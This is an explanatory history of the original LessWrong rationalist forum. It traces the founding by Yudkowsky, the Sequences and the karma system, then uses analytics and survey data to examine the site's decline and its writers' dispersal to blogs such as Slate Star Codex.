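# The decline of the original LessWrong and the dispersal of rationalist writing, 2013 to 2017

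## What LessWrong was and how it worked

LessWrong is a community blog and discussion forum about human reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in February 2009. The rationalist community, a loose network of people who met online and in person to work on thinking more accurately, grew around it. Much of the early public discussion of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe up to and including human extinction, took place there. *History of Less Wrong* (Deku-shrub, Worley and colleagues) dates the peak of activity to 2011 to 2013 and the trough to 2016 and 2017. AI risk was Yudkowsky's chief concern and a large part of why the site existed, yet it became a subject of general public debate in the same years that activity on the forum fell.

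The original LessWrong ran on software derived from that of Reddit, a site where readers vote links and comments up and down. A rebuilt site opened as a public test version in September 2017, and the original ran until March 2018.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

The site grew out of a failure to persuade. In 2000 Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism and superintelligent machines, and in July of that year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists both dates. The institute, which changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, works to ensure that smarter-than-human AI, if people build it, turns out well for them. Yudkowsky, a full-time research fellow there, described it as a small charity funded mainly by individual donations.

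On the SL4 mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky kept meeting people who, in his view, could not reason well enough to follow his argument. According to Deku-shrub and colleagues, he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. He went quiet to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He planned to return to research once there was a self-sustaining culture that could supply new researchers.

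The teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, opened in November 2006. He opened it in association with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The bias in the title is cognitive bias, psychologists' term for systematic errors in human thinking. An early snapshot of the blog lists twenty-one contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Yudkowsky became the principal ones. nameandnature (2008) recommended the blog to readers of a personal journal and thought Yudkowsky's posts worthwhile even for people who found his ideas about AI silly.

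From August 2007 Yudkowsky posted every day, because he thought a daily deadline would make him write faster. He judged the experiment a smashing success and put the traffic at around a quarter of a million page views a month. AI was a recurring topic. In November and December 2008 he and Hanson argued on the blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would outrun the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky thought likely and Hanson did not. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

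In January 2009 Yudkowsky announced a sister site where any reader could post and vote. One reader doubted it would work, replying that writing good posts regularly would take a serious blogger's commitment and that anyone ready to make it might as well start their own venue. A test version went live in late February, and according to Rice, the site opened to ordinary posters on 5 March 2009. Yudkowsky moved his old posts there as starting material, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

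### What the Sequences argued, and why

Those old posts and the ones Yudkowsky wrote in the new site's first weeks are the founding texts of LessWrong. They are called the Sequences because he grouped his essays into series to be read in order. Rob Bensinger, who edited them into a book in 2015, counted 333 essays from those years and about 600,000 words in all. His announcement, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), lists twenty-six series on subjects including evolution, the misuse of words, quantum physics and the nature of value.

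There are many more ways to miss the truth than to find it. Some errors come from missing information or bad luck, but biases, as LessWrong's summaries of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* use the word, come from the structure of the mind itself. A reader who commented on Bensinger's announcement illustrated the difference with a university where seven in ten students are women. Someone who watches ten students enter through the university gate may count more or fewer than seven women by chance. Someone who counts at the door of the mostly male physics department will tend to be misled in the same direction, however many students they watch.

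Yudkowsky's alternative was to treat beliefs as probabilities that evidence should move by definite amounts. His essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* illustrates this. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30 per cent chance of having an infection and a 40 per cent chance of developing a fever, and would raise the estimate for infection to 60 per cent if the fever appeared. The average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal the present one: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × *x* = 0.3, which makes *x* 0.1. So if no fever appears, the doctor must lower the estimate to 10 per cent. A doctor who would treat fever as a sign of infection but ignore its absence has made a mistake in arithmetic. Another essay, *The Bottom Line*, describes someone who writes a conclusion at the bottom of the page and then fills in arguments above it. However clever the arguments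 are, they can't make the conclusion any truer, because the writer settled on it before thinking of them.

Yudkowsky estimated that about 60 per cent of the ideas in his essays were standard in at least one academic field, another 25 per cent were available elsewhere to anyone who looked hard, and 15 per cent were original. He was not a neutral judge of his own work. He gave the estimate in the comments under *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), an anniversary post on Slate Star Codex by Scott Alexander, who had become a regular LessWrong contributor soon after the launch. Another commenter there called the work a really good popularisation, especially for people who would never open a social psychology textbook. Alexander had a philosophy degree when he first read the essays and remembered being shocked and excited by them, but by 2014 he thought they read like a very well-written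 introductory course.

The essays had a purpose beyond self-improvement. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky described a "not-so-hidden agenda". He argued that many good causes need supporters who reason a little better than usual, and that his own institute was such an extreme case that, after years of getting bogged down, he had turned to creating rationalists. His reasoning was roughly that people had to learn the basics before an appeal to save the world through AI research could succeed. Unless they knew about scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as much for a few thousand victims as for a few million, they would favor an appeal on behalf of sick kittens and see no reason to distrust the warmer feeling it gave them.

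A newcomer could read the site for a long time without noticing any of this. Artificial intelligence was one of many topics, along with economics and self-improvement, and Rice notes that in its first days the site even banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and friendly AI (Yudkowsky's term for AI that is safe and beneficial). LessWrong was a forum about reasoning whose founder hoped that good reasoners would come to share his worry, so its success depended on keeping the people who had come for the reasoning.

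Yudkowsky later wrote in his preface to *Rationality* that his largest mistake in the Sequences was not seeing that the hard part of learning this way of thinking was practising it. His second largest was choosing grand, abstract problems as examples when everyday ones would have served readers better. He also regretted his open scorn for ideas he thought stupid, since a community might learn to treat low-status outsiders with the same contempt.

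### Karma, Main and Discussion

Readers could vote every post and comment up or down, and the votes on each member's contributions made up a running score called karma. The rules below are those of the mature site, as described by Yudkowsky (2009) and later editors in *About Less Wrong*.

| | Main | Discussion | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | polished essays | links, questions, early ideas | replies to either |
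| Karma needed to post | 20 | 2 | none |
| Effect of one vote on the author's karma | ±10 | ±1 | ±1 |

The site collapsed comments that fell to −3, hiding them from most readers. Members could cast downvotes only up to four times their own karma, so a person who had never contributed could cast none. The cap restrained newcomers far more than veterans, because someone with 5,000 karma could cast 20,000 downvotes.

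The tenfold weight on essays made writing one risky. In the *Spring 2010 Meta Thread* (2010), where members discussed how the site was run, one member described a newcomer who had just earned the 20 points needed to post. If the newcomer's first essay ended at −3, which was fairly common, they would lose 30 points and be left with −10, fewer than when they joined. The same score would barely affect an established writer with thousands of points. The member wanted a higher threshold to protect beginners from posting too soon.

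At first the site had only one section for posts. The Discussion section was added later for material that was not ready for Main or did not suit it, and readers liked it immediately. In the comments on the announcement, *We Have a New Discussion Area*, one reader called it much less intimidating than writing a main post. Another already preferred it to the main site because it did not encourage people to stretch a one-paragraph point to five paragraphs. Authors could also try a post in Discussion and move it to Main if readers liked it. Separately, editors promoted the best posts to the front page, judging them by novelty, clarity, importance and popularity, so that casual visitors saw a selection and regulars saw everything.

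The open threads were less formal than Discussion. They were catch-all pages for questions and small talk, and each ran from Monday to Sunday. In a typical request from *Open Thread, May 18* (2015), a web developer about to start a master's degree in computational statistics asked for books on typography and displaying data. The site's wiki opened a week after posting did and held definitions of the community's jargon, an index to the Sequences and a directory of local groups. Any logged-in member could list a meetup. The default meetup, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*, was people sitting around chatting, though some groups played board games or did structured reasoning exercises. Members surveyed the readership in 2009 and then yearly from 2011 to 2014.

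Custom governed much of members' behaviour. The LessWrong Wiki asked members to vote on whether a comment improved the reader's picture of the world, and advised against voting merely to agree or disagree. It also described a norm that "semi-prohibits" politics. Contemporary politics was not a core topic, but a writer could probably use a political example to make a larger point about reasoning, provided they had first read four of Yudkowsky's essays on how politics distorts thought. Moderators had no clear rule to enforce. Members mostly enforced the norm by voting, and they could disagree about what it allowed.

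Writers were also expected to know the site's earlier essays. A post that repeated an error the Sequences warned against would probably draw downvotes and a link to the relevant essay. The editors told newcomers that the core essays were enough to start with, and that informed dissent was welcome and often scored very well. But they warned that some claims needed a great deal of preparation, such as that one's god exists or that one has an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. This custom spared regulars from repeating the same arguments, but a newcomer with a new idea had to read several hundred thousand words first or risk a public rebuke.

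### Who ran the site, and who gathered round it

MIRI owned LessWrong, while Trike Apps, a consultancy in Melbourne, built, hosted and maintained the software. The code was open, and Yudkowsky invited volunteer programmers to improve it. The Future of Humanity Institute was listed on the site as a sponsor. According to Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019), the forum ran on volunteer hours until the 2017 relaunch gave it a dedicated development team. Changing how votes worked, for instance, required a decision from people whose main business was AI research and work from programmers with other commitments.

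Several related projects drew on LessWrong's readers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took that name in 2012, teaches reasoning skills in workshops. In his preface, Yudkowsky credited it with correcting his neglect of practice. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Three of its founders commented on LessWrong: Toby Ord, who started the giving pledge group Giving What We Can in 2009, and William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, who started the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2011. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that they had come to effective altruism from charity work, and that LessWrong had mostly helped to spread and ground their ideas. But he reported in 2014 that 30 per cent of LessWrong's members considered themselves effective altruists, and that together they gave more than a million dollars a year.

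The most popular introduction to LessWrong was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Yudkowsky published it online in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. The book also brought in donors to MIRI. Rice cites a MIRI survey of people who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013, four of whom had first come across the institute through the book.

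### The end of the Sequences

Yudkowsky had stopped posting daily well before the novel began. His last series, LessWrong's *The Craft and The Community (Sequence)*, ran through March and April 2009 and covered how to build groups of rationalists who could improve the art together. Its closing essay, *Final Words*, appeared on 27 April 2009 (the community's *Seq Rerun Final Words* gives the same date), and a notice headed *The End (of Sequences)* went up that day. Ordinary members had been able to post for less than eight weeks by then, so the original LessWrong ran for nearly all its life without the daily essays that had drawn its first readers.

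Yudkowsky knew the risk, having written four days earlier, in *Go Forth and Create the Art!* (2009), that every community he had tried to build before had decayed as soon as he withdrew some of his attention. He hoped that karma would prevent it this time. In the same post he left the rest of the work to his readers, asking them to attempt something difficult and report what they had learned. One reader warned him not to expect too much of an audience made up mostly of computer programmers looking for something to read when they should be working. Another asked whether he was cutting back, and he answered that he was, but not to zero and not yet.

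## How far activity fell, and when

LessWrong lost more than a third of its traffic in the month after Yudkowsky stopped posting daily, but it recovered within a year. Rice's *LessWrong analytics post* gives the site's daily counts from Google Analytics, which records visits to web pages. They average about 8,800 pageviews a day in April 2009 and about 5,600 in May. The site was getting 11,000 a day by January 2010 and 24,800 in April 2011, two years after the Sequences ended. The end of the daily essays therefore does not by itself explain the site's later decline.

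Later estimates date the decline to 2011, early 2012 or 2015, while a survey at the end of 2014 found no good evidence of a decline. These findings differ mostly because they are based on counts of different people.

| Measure | Whom or what it counts | Start of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per month | new writing in the Discussion section | 2011 |
| Pageviews | anyone who opens a page, member or not | early 2012 |
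| Active members | people who post, comment or vote in a given month | slow from about 2011, steep from 2015 |
| Survey turnout | readers willing to fill in a long questionnaire | not visible by the end of 2014 |

### Readers

In January 2017 Vipul Naik obtained the analytics data from Kaj Sotala, a long-time contributor, and sponsored Rice to write them up. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* counts 52.2 million pageviews in 19.7 million visits. These totals are approximate because Google Analytics works from samples when traffic is heavy. Rice saw a general decline starting in early 2012, with a small upturn at the end of the period, by which time members had begun trying to revive the site.

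The site had 52.2 million pageviews over the 2,869 days that the data cover, or about 18,200 a day. On the community's own wiki, Deku-shrub and colleagues put peak traffic at "over 15,000 pageviews a day". That is literally true, but 15,000 is below the eight-year average, so it is a poor description of the peak. The figure is probably out of date, since the site averaged about 15,900 pageviews a day in October 2010, when it was still growing fast. Daily traffic in the busiest months was at least 50% higher than the wiki's figure.

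Monthly averages are a safer guide to activity than single-day counts, which could go far higher, presumably when a popular site linked to a post. On 16 July 2009 LessWrong had 27,317 visits, more than ten times as many as a few days earlier. Those visits produced only 34,454 pageviews, so most visitors must have read one page and left. On 29 September 2010 the site had 53,376 pageviews, and the next day it had 17,150.

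Even the averages are a poor measure of how active the forum was, because people searching the web would have kept finding the most viewed pages even if every member had stopped writing. The most viewed page in the site's history, with 681,000 pageviews, was a post called *Don't Get Offended*, which members had given a modest score of 32. A reader of Rice's analysis pointed out that the post ranked highly on Google for the words in its title. Another of the top twenty, about exams that American pupils take for university credit, had a score of 4. Half of the twenty were essays, stories or series that Yudkowsky had written before May 2009.

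This probably explains why readership held up so well. Rice's daily counts add up to between 10 and 11 million pageviews by the middle of May 2011. That leaves nearly 42 million for the next five and a half years, or about 20,000 a day, well above the 2010 level. Visits were shorter, though, with visitors opening fewer than three pages on average over the whole period, compared with four in April 2011. One reader took the charts to mean that pageviews had still not dropped below their 2010 level by January 2017, even if commenting had. Another noted that LessWrong's traffic had stayed five to ten times higher than that of the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the places its writers had gone.

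### Writers

Members noticed the loss of new writing well before anyone published the traffic figures. In 2014 one member's post, *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, charted the Discussion section using a dataset that another member, Alexandros, had compiled. The number of posts per month fell steadily from 2011, though the trend was less clear in the final year of the data. Total monthly karma also fell, while average karma per post stayed about the same.

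The steady scores rule out the most comforting explanation, that people were posting less but better. If a typical post scored 20 points in 2011, and half the writers and half the readers had left by 2014, each remaining post would have had half as many potential voters and, at equal quality, should have scored about 10. Because scores held steady instead, the person who made the charts concluded that participation had dropped more steeply than visiting. The inference is reasonable, and Rice's later figures support it, but the charts leave out every post with a score of zero or less, so the average would not show whether bad posts had become more common.

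In the comments, one member said that a friend who had been on LessWrong since 2010 and had lived among San Francisco Bay Area rationalists thought it best to see the site "as an archive". The traffic data fit that description fairly well, since people were still reading the site and much of what they read was years old.

The fullest count of participants is *Data Analysis of LW*, published in 2019 by a member of the team behind the rebuilt site. It counts the people who posted, commented, voted or read while logged in during each month of the site's life. By most of these measures, the original LessWrong peaked around 2011 and then stayed level or declined slowly until 2015, when what the analysis calls "The Great Decline of 2015-2017" began. Newcomers almost stopped commenting in the months before the relaunch. The share of authors who had begun posting within the past 90 days, which had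 been nearly constant until then, also changed in those years.

The analysis averages over three months, so it cannot date a turning point precisely. It excludes posts with two upvotes or fewer but includes meetup announcements, and these could have made the number of active authors overstate the health of the discussion. It also covers only people with accounts. Visitors who were not logged in viewed more than ten times as many pages, so membership could fall steeply with little effect on total traffic.

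Up to 2014, the median user visited the site on four or five days a month. In 2018 and 2019, after the site was rebuilt, that fell to two or three. The analysis suggests that the loss of comments may be connected with this drop, because someone in the middle of an argument has a reason to return. Posting, voting and viewing all revived after the relaunch, but commenting did not come near its earlier level. One veteran recalled in 2018 that the site had once received hundreds of comments a day, so many that keeping up had meant writing a program to collect them.

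The counts fit a slow decline followed by a collapse. From 2011 people wrote fewer posts, but the number of participants fell only a little and new visitors kept arriving from search engines. From 2015 the members themselves left. An explanation has to cover both stages, and a cause already at work in 2011 does not by itself account for the collapse four years later.

### What the surveys counted

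The community's own surveys did not show the first stage of the decline. Scott Alexander ran them until 2014, and in that year's report, *2014 Survey Results*, he compared the turnout with the year before. The 2014 survey had 1,503 respondents in 27 days, while the 2013 survey had 1,636 in 40 days. Responses were still arriving at about ten a day when he closed the form, and another thirteen days at that rate would have brought the total to 1,633, nearly the same as in 2013. Alexander concluded that there was no good evidence that the population had declined, though a very small decline was possible.

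He was right about the population he was measuring, but the people who answered were readers, and many of them had never written on the site. A forum can lose most of its conversation without losing many such readers. Alexander had already warned against treating readers and writers as the same in *2011 Survey Results*. Of 1,090 respondents that year, 165 reported having no karma and 406 skipped the question, so he could show only that 519 posted on LessWrong. In 2014, 728 respondents, about half, said they had ever commented or posted.

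Nobody ran a survey in 2015. By the 2016 survey, members were talking about a diaspora of writers and readers who had moved from LessWrong to other places online. The announcement, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), said the organisers wanted "a glimpse of the size and shape of the LessWrong diaspora". The main organiser, a member who went by Namespace, was building a website called FortForecast. The project had begun as market research for that site, so the questionnaire also asked what people would want from a successor to LessWrong. It kept many questions from Alexander's earlier surveys, which makes some comparison possible.

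Respondents reached the two surveys in different ways, however. The 2016 announcement included a request for readers to share the survey with friends who were less connected to LessWrong but moved in associated circles. In the comments, Namespace asked Alexander to share it with Slate Star Codex readers. Alexander did, and several others also shared the survey, including Ozy Frantz, who wrote another popular blog. Namespace recalled that distant venues promoted it without being asked because the title included "Diaspora".

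*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that the survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and drew 3,083 respondents. The median respondent took about 40 minutes. Many gave up before the end. About 2,400 answered the question about sex, 2,058 said how they used LessWrong, and 1,950 answered the questions about where else they were active.

Among those who answered the question about use, about 670 had commented or posted on LessWrong at some point, and 312 people said they had commented in the past year. So roughly half of the site's past contributors had gone quiet, which is a serious loss for a forum. Most attention went to a higher figure, the 84.6 per cent who had not commented in the past year. Namespace thought it a damning portrait of the site's vitality, but it overstates the decline because it includes people who had never commented. There were 1,390 of them, and they would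 have counted as silent even in the site's best year.

Frequent commenters are rare in healthy venues too. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) reported that 99 of 5,335 respondents, just under 2 per cent, commented at least once a week. On LessWrong, 24 people, just over 1 per cent, had commented more than once a week over the past year. Slate Star Codex had the larger audience, so a similar rate produced many more frequent commenters.

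### Where people had gone

The 2016 survey asked respondents which communities they were active in and let them choose as many as they liked. The published percentages are shares of all respondents whose answers the organisers kept, including more than a thousand who did not answer this part of the questionnaire. The shares are higher among the 1,950 who did.

| Venue | Active there | Share of all respondents | Share of those who answered |
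|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The second set of percentages is fairer, because someone who quit the questionnaire halfway through has not said that they avoid LessWrong. The ranking is the same with either total. More people were active on Slate Star Codex than on LessWrong and Tumblr combined. The numbers active on LessWrong and on Tumblr, a blogging network where posts spread as users repost them, differed by three.

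Reading habits had shifted further. Of those who answered the question about each blog, 1,137 regularly read Slate Star Codex and 239 regularly read LessWrong, although another 642 read LessWrong sometimes. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had 325 regular readers on his Facebook page, more than LessWrong had in this sample.

The sample favours Slate Star Codex because Alexander advertised the survey there, and readers who followed his link might have had no other connection with LessWrong. The size of the blog's lead is therefore unreliable. The existence of a lead is much more credible, because the survey also ran on LessWrong and still only 353 respondents called themselves active there.

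### Moved or shrunk?

Namespace read the turnout as good news. The number of respondents had more than doubled since 2014, which seemed consistent with the idea that the community had migrated more than it had declined. If that were right, activity on LessWrong would have fallen mostly because people had moved elsewhere.

The apparent doubling came mostly from counting partial responses. In *HOWTO*, a 2017 post, Namespace explained that the figure of more than 3,000 included them and that a little over 1,600 responses were complete. Alexander had used Google Forms, which normally records answers only when the respondent submits the whole form. The proper comparison is therefore probably between his 1,503 responses and the roughly 1,600 complete ones in the later survey, which ran longer and was advertised far more widely.

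In 2014 Alexander also gave Slate Star Codex readers a separate questionnaire, *SSC Survey* (2014), and told those who had already filled in the LessWrong survey that they could skip this one. Blog readers who did not use LessWrong were therefore missing from the 1,503 LessWrong respondents, whereas in 2016 the organisers invited everybody to the same survey. The blog had many readers, and 5,500 people responded when it ran its own survey in January 2017.

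A comparison of who answered in each year shows where the extra respondents came from.

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Days open | 27 | 39 |
| Had read LessWrong without ever registering | 528 | 1,120 |
| Had ever commented or posted there | 728 | 668 |
| Attended meetups regularly | 154 | 157 |
| Found LessWrong through Slate Star Codex | 40 | 241 |

Nearly all the growth was among people who had never taken part in the forum. The number who had found LessWrong through Alexander's blog rose sixfold, though the question was worded slightly differently in the two surveys, so the ratio may not be exact. Respondents were also less familiar with the founding texts, with 28 per cent saying they had read all or almost all of the Sequences in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2016. Many of the new respondents had started at Slate Star Codex rather than moving there from LessWrong, and some had hardly visited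 the older site.

Among people with a closer connection, the numbers barely changed. Regular meetup-goers went from 154 to 157. The count of past contributors fell from 728 to 668, but 668 is a minimum because about a thousand respondents never reached the question. The true figure could easily have matched or exceeded the 2014 count. If there was a real fall, it suggests that the survey no longer reached some past contributors, since wider advertising should have found more of them and the total number of people who have ever commented on a site can only grow.

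Migration thus fairly describes a core of several hundred people who were still around in 2016, about half of whom no longer wrote on LessWrong. The survey shows that the new venues, and one blog in particular, had gathered their own audience, but it cannot show that the community as a whole had kept its size, let alone doubled.

Survey turnout is weak evidence of how active the community was, as the next survey shows. In 2017 Namespace dropped "Diaspora" from the title, Alexander and the other bloggers did not link to the survey, and about 300 people completed it. That was about four-fifths fewer than the year before, but the community had not shrunk by that much. The drop was partly due to the software, which showed many visitors a false message that their answers could not be saved, and to the length of the questionnaire. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, later tested the effect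 of publicity by advertising a survey in one place after another and watching for new responses over the following day or two, and the responses came in peaks and troughs. The 2022 survey drew 186 people, fewer than in 2017, although the rebuilt site had by then been running for five years.

When Namespace asked people why they had not taken the 2017 survey, many said they had never heard of it, and the most common complaint was its length. Others had seen it but assumed it was meant for someone else. They said they had no affiliation with LessWrong, although they had read the Sequences and were talking in a Slate Star Codex chatroom.

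## Why the founding authors stopped writing there

In an early draft of the community's wiki page on the site's history, Deku-shrub and colleagues wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped taking part in LessWrong between June and October 2013, and that his withdrawal triggered the exit of many others. The revised page instead gives several reasons why many core members stopped posting around 2013. The community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing, and other projects took up more of their time. MIRI had gained enough support for Yudkowsky to concentrate on research, and CFAR was developing its techniques mostly offline. Well-known writers wanted their own blogs, where they didn't have to ask whether a subject was acceptable.

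The draft attributed LessWrong's decline to the loss of one man, whereas the revision attributed it to the loss of several people who left separately, for only loosely connected reasons. The dates of their posts help to decide between these accounts.

### Yudkowsky

When Yudkowsky ended the daily essays in April 2009, he told readers that others could replace him on LessWrong more easily than in his other work, and that a lasting community would have to run without him. He planned to write at most one post a week, but *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, a list by Issa Rice (username riceissa), shows 43 posts between June and December of that year, or about three a fortnight. The counts below come from the same list, which includes short notices as well as essays but not comments.

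| Period | Posts | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2009 | 43 | essays, decision theory, meetup notices |
| January to mid-March 2010 | 13 | essays, many on how to argue |
| Mid-March to December 2010 | 4 | event notices, a job advertisement, a request |
| 2011 | 12 | essays on mental habits, requests for help |
| January to September 2012 | 9 | recruiting for CFAR, a reply to a critic |
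| October to December 2012 | 20 | a series on truth, causation and logic |
| January to mid-September 2013 | 21 | research, decision theory, announcements |
| Mid-September 2013 to June 2016 | 0 | |

Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in February 2010, and after 14 March he posted no essay on LessWrong until the following January. He was also drafting a book on rationality, and he later told readers that the drafts had come out unexciting. He suspected that the novel, which he was writing in his off hours, had taken the energy the book needed.

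But he came back, and the last three months of 2012 were his busiest since the summer of 2009. He kept posting often into 2013 but stopped abruptly after a post on 16 September about how to cooperate with agents whose ideas of fairness differ from one's own. His next post, in July 2016, was a reworking of an old essay.

Yudkowsky described what he planned to do instead at a meeting the following month, October 2013, between MIRI's leaders and three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and "factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible". His own next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI, and he thought he might put the first draft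 on Facebook. In June he had posted the second instalment of a series on those same problems on LessWrong, but it was no longer the obvious place for this work.

Unpleasant comments may also have driven founding authors away, though the evidence is second-hand. It comes from comments on *LessWrong 2.0* (2015), in which Vaniver, a long-standing member, proposed either repairing the site or closing it to new posts. A former top-ten contributor recalled, without being certain, that Yudkowsky had said he left because of nasty comments. Another commenter remembered Yudkowsky and other major contributors complaining that the site had become unpleasantly nitpicky. This commenter thought that any well-known thinker attracts people who hope to gain status by making him look stupid, but had also heard the complaint from contributors who were never famous.

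Readers' votes do not show much hostility. The median score of Yudkowsky's posts on riceissa's list is 42 for 2012 and 39 for 2013, though some of those votes may date from later years. But an essay that readers upvote can still attract nitpicking in the comments, and Yudkowsky had other quarrels too. In the last days of 2012 he posted twice about what he would delete from the site, and in February 2013 he announced an uncensored discussion thread on Reddit. The unpleasantness probably made it easier to leave. But he still wrote 41 posts in the twelve months before he stopped, so his new priorities at MIRI seem to explain the timing better.

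### Muehlhauser and MIRI's turn to mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog, was one of the site's most prolific authors in the years after the Sequences. In August 2011 Yudkowsky asked members to help pay for Muehlhauser to work at MIRI. He was running it by the end of the year and stayed until 2015. The job, which he had found through LessWrong, left him less time to write for the site.

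Under him the institute also changed what it wanted from the public. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) explained that the institute had once done research, offered rationality training and run the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. By April 2013 CFAR had taken over the training, Singularity University had acquired the Summit, and MIRI's own work was research. MIRI had also decided to put less effort into outreach, because it doubted that more publicity would do much good and because research groups at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige, were starting to speak about AI risk. The statement did not mention LessWrong.

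MIRI's research became harder for the forum's readers to follow. It had previously written introductions to its ideas for newcomers and "strategic research" on how AI might develop and which interventions would help. An educated amateur could follow and debate both. In 2013 it moved most of its effort to mathematical problems in Friendly AI. For example, an AI that rewrites itself needs grounds for trusting its successor's reasoning, but by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

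MIRI argued that good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people knew enough to do it, and others could not easily catch up, because hardly anyone had written the existing analysis down clearly. That analysis also rested on assumptions that many academics rejected. A mathematician, by contrast, can work on a well-stated problem without believing that AI is dangerous. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its own blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented within hours.

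That result came from a workshop of four people in November 2012. Twelve attended the second workshop, and MIRI expected later ones to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. At the October meeting, Muehlhauser gave further reasons for the change. He thought that nobody else would do the technical work, that some strategic insights would come only from trying to design safe systems, and that technical problems attracted the smartest people. He also said that other groups, including CFAR, were now doing the community-building that had occupied MIRI for most of its history. Yudkowsky said they wanted to gather a community of people who do research, rather than people who would influence somebody else. Most readers of a general forum about reasoning would never belong to such a community.

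Steinhardt was not persuaded, and doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the problem. He also thought that building safety into an AI from the start, as Yudkowsky wanted, requires the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because the builders have to be convinced before they begin. If he was right, MIRI was cutting back on outreach even though its own approach made outreach especially important.

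MIRI had not found a larger audience elsewhere either. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, about 75 people came to a book launch that September, most of them close friends of the institute. Its public talks drew about 40 people at Stanford, 30 at Oxford and 15 at the software company Heroku. LessWrong had far more readers than that, even in its decline. MIRI had concluded that it no longer lacked a general audience.

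### Alexander and Hanson

Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, opened his blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. This was seven months before Yudkowsky's last post and during one of his productive spells, so the early draft of the wiki page must be wrong about Alexander's departure, the most important after Yudkowsky's. Alexander still kept his LessWrong account and ran the community survey for two more years while publishing his essays on the blog.

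Vaniver suspected that Alexander owed much of his mainstream attention to having a one-man blog, because outsiders could link to it more safely than to a forum like LessWrong, where his essays had appeared alongside whatever strangers wrote. By 2015 each of his blog posts was drawing hundreds of comments. On Tumblr he described the people still using LessWrong, with a few exceptions, as "some kind of pack of unquiet spirits" who had moved in after the founding members abandoned it.

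Robin Hanson is a different case because he never moved to LessWrong and kept writing at Overcoming Bias. When Overcoming Bias was a group blog, would-be contributors had to email Hanson, who could reject them, whereas anyone with a little karma could post on LessWrong. Others still shared his ideas on the forum. In June 2012, for instance, Yudkowsky posted Hanson's view that plastination, a way of preserving brains, had matured and needed funding.

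LessWrong's traffic nearly tripled between April 2009 and April 2011 without him, though he was one of the two principal authors of its parent blog. A forum of this kind could evidently grow while a founder published his best work elsewhere, at least if there were other writers to read.

### Workshops and living rooms

CFAR began in public, on LessWrong. In January 2012 Yudkowsky advertised there for someone to design a rationality curriculum, then asked readers to suggest a name for the new organisation. Between March and May he published three posts on single skills, such as being specific and avoiding motivated cognition (reasoning towards the answer one wants), but the series ended there. By the time of MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), CFAR was an independent charity that ran entirely on its own funding, and its main product was the workshop.

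There was a good argument for teaching in person. Yudkowsky came to think that the Sequences had neglected practice, and Vaniver similarly argued that the essays could give people a philosophical foundation but that practical training needed more than articles and books. However, people who did not attend learned little of what CFAR had found out. Late in 2015, nearly four years after the search for someone to write the curriculum, one commenter on the proposal wrote that "we know a fair bit of applied rationality" that the Sequences had not successfully conveyed, and that it was now possible to make a more serious attempt in writing.

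Vaniver thought CFAR had been right to keep some distance from LessWrong and its peculiarities. But he also thought that many causes could benefit when someone read LessWrong and adopted its way of thinking, while most contributed little writing in return. He called this free riding. CFAR's staff were a partial exception, since they were among the most frequent contributors left from the founding group.

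Workshops also turned people who had known each other only as usernames into friends. According to the member who had passed on a friend's description of LessWrong as an archive, participants stayed in touch through private mailing lists and Facebook, many moved to the Bay Area, and some started businesses or shared houses there. With these other connections, they no longer needed LessWrong to talk to one another.

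Alicorn, one of the best-regarded early authors, wrote in a comment on *LessWrong 2.0* that she had an old list of half-baked ideas for posts. She could go weeks without meeting anyone who wasn't at least close to the rationalist community, so she could raise an idea at a party or "when my roommates come downstairs" instead. Posting an essay would expose her to what she called increasingly noisy judgement about whether it was in the right section, or even on the right website.

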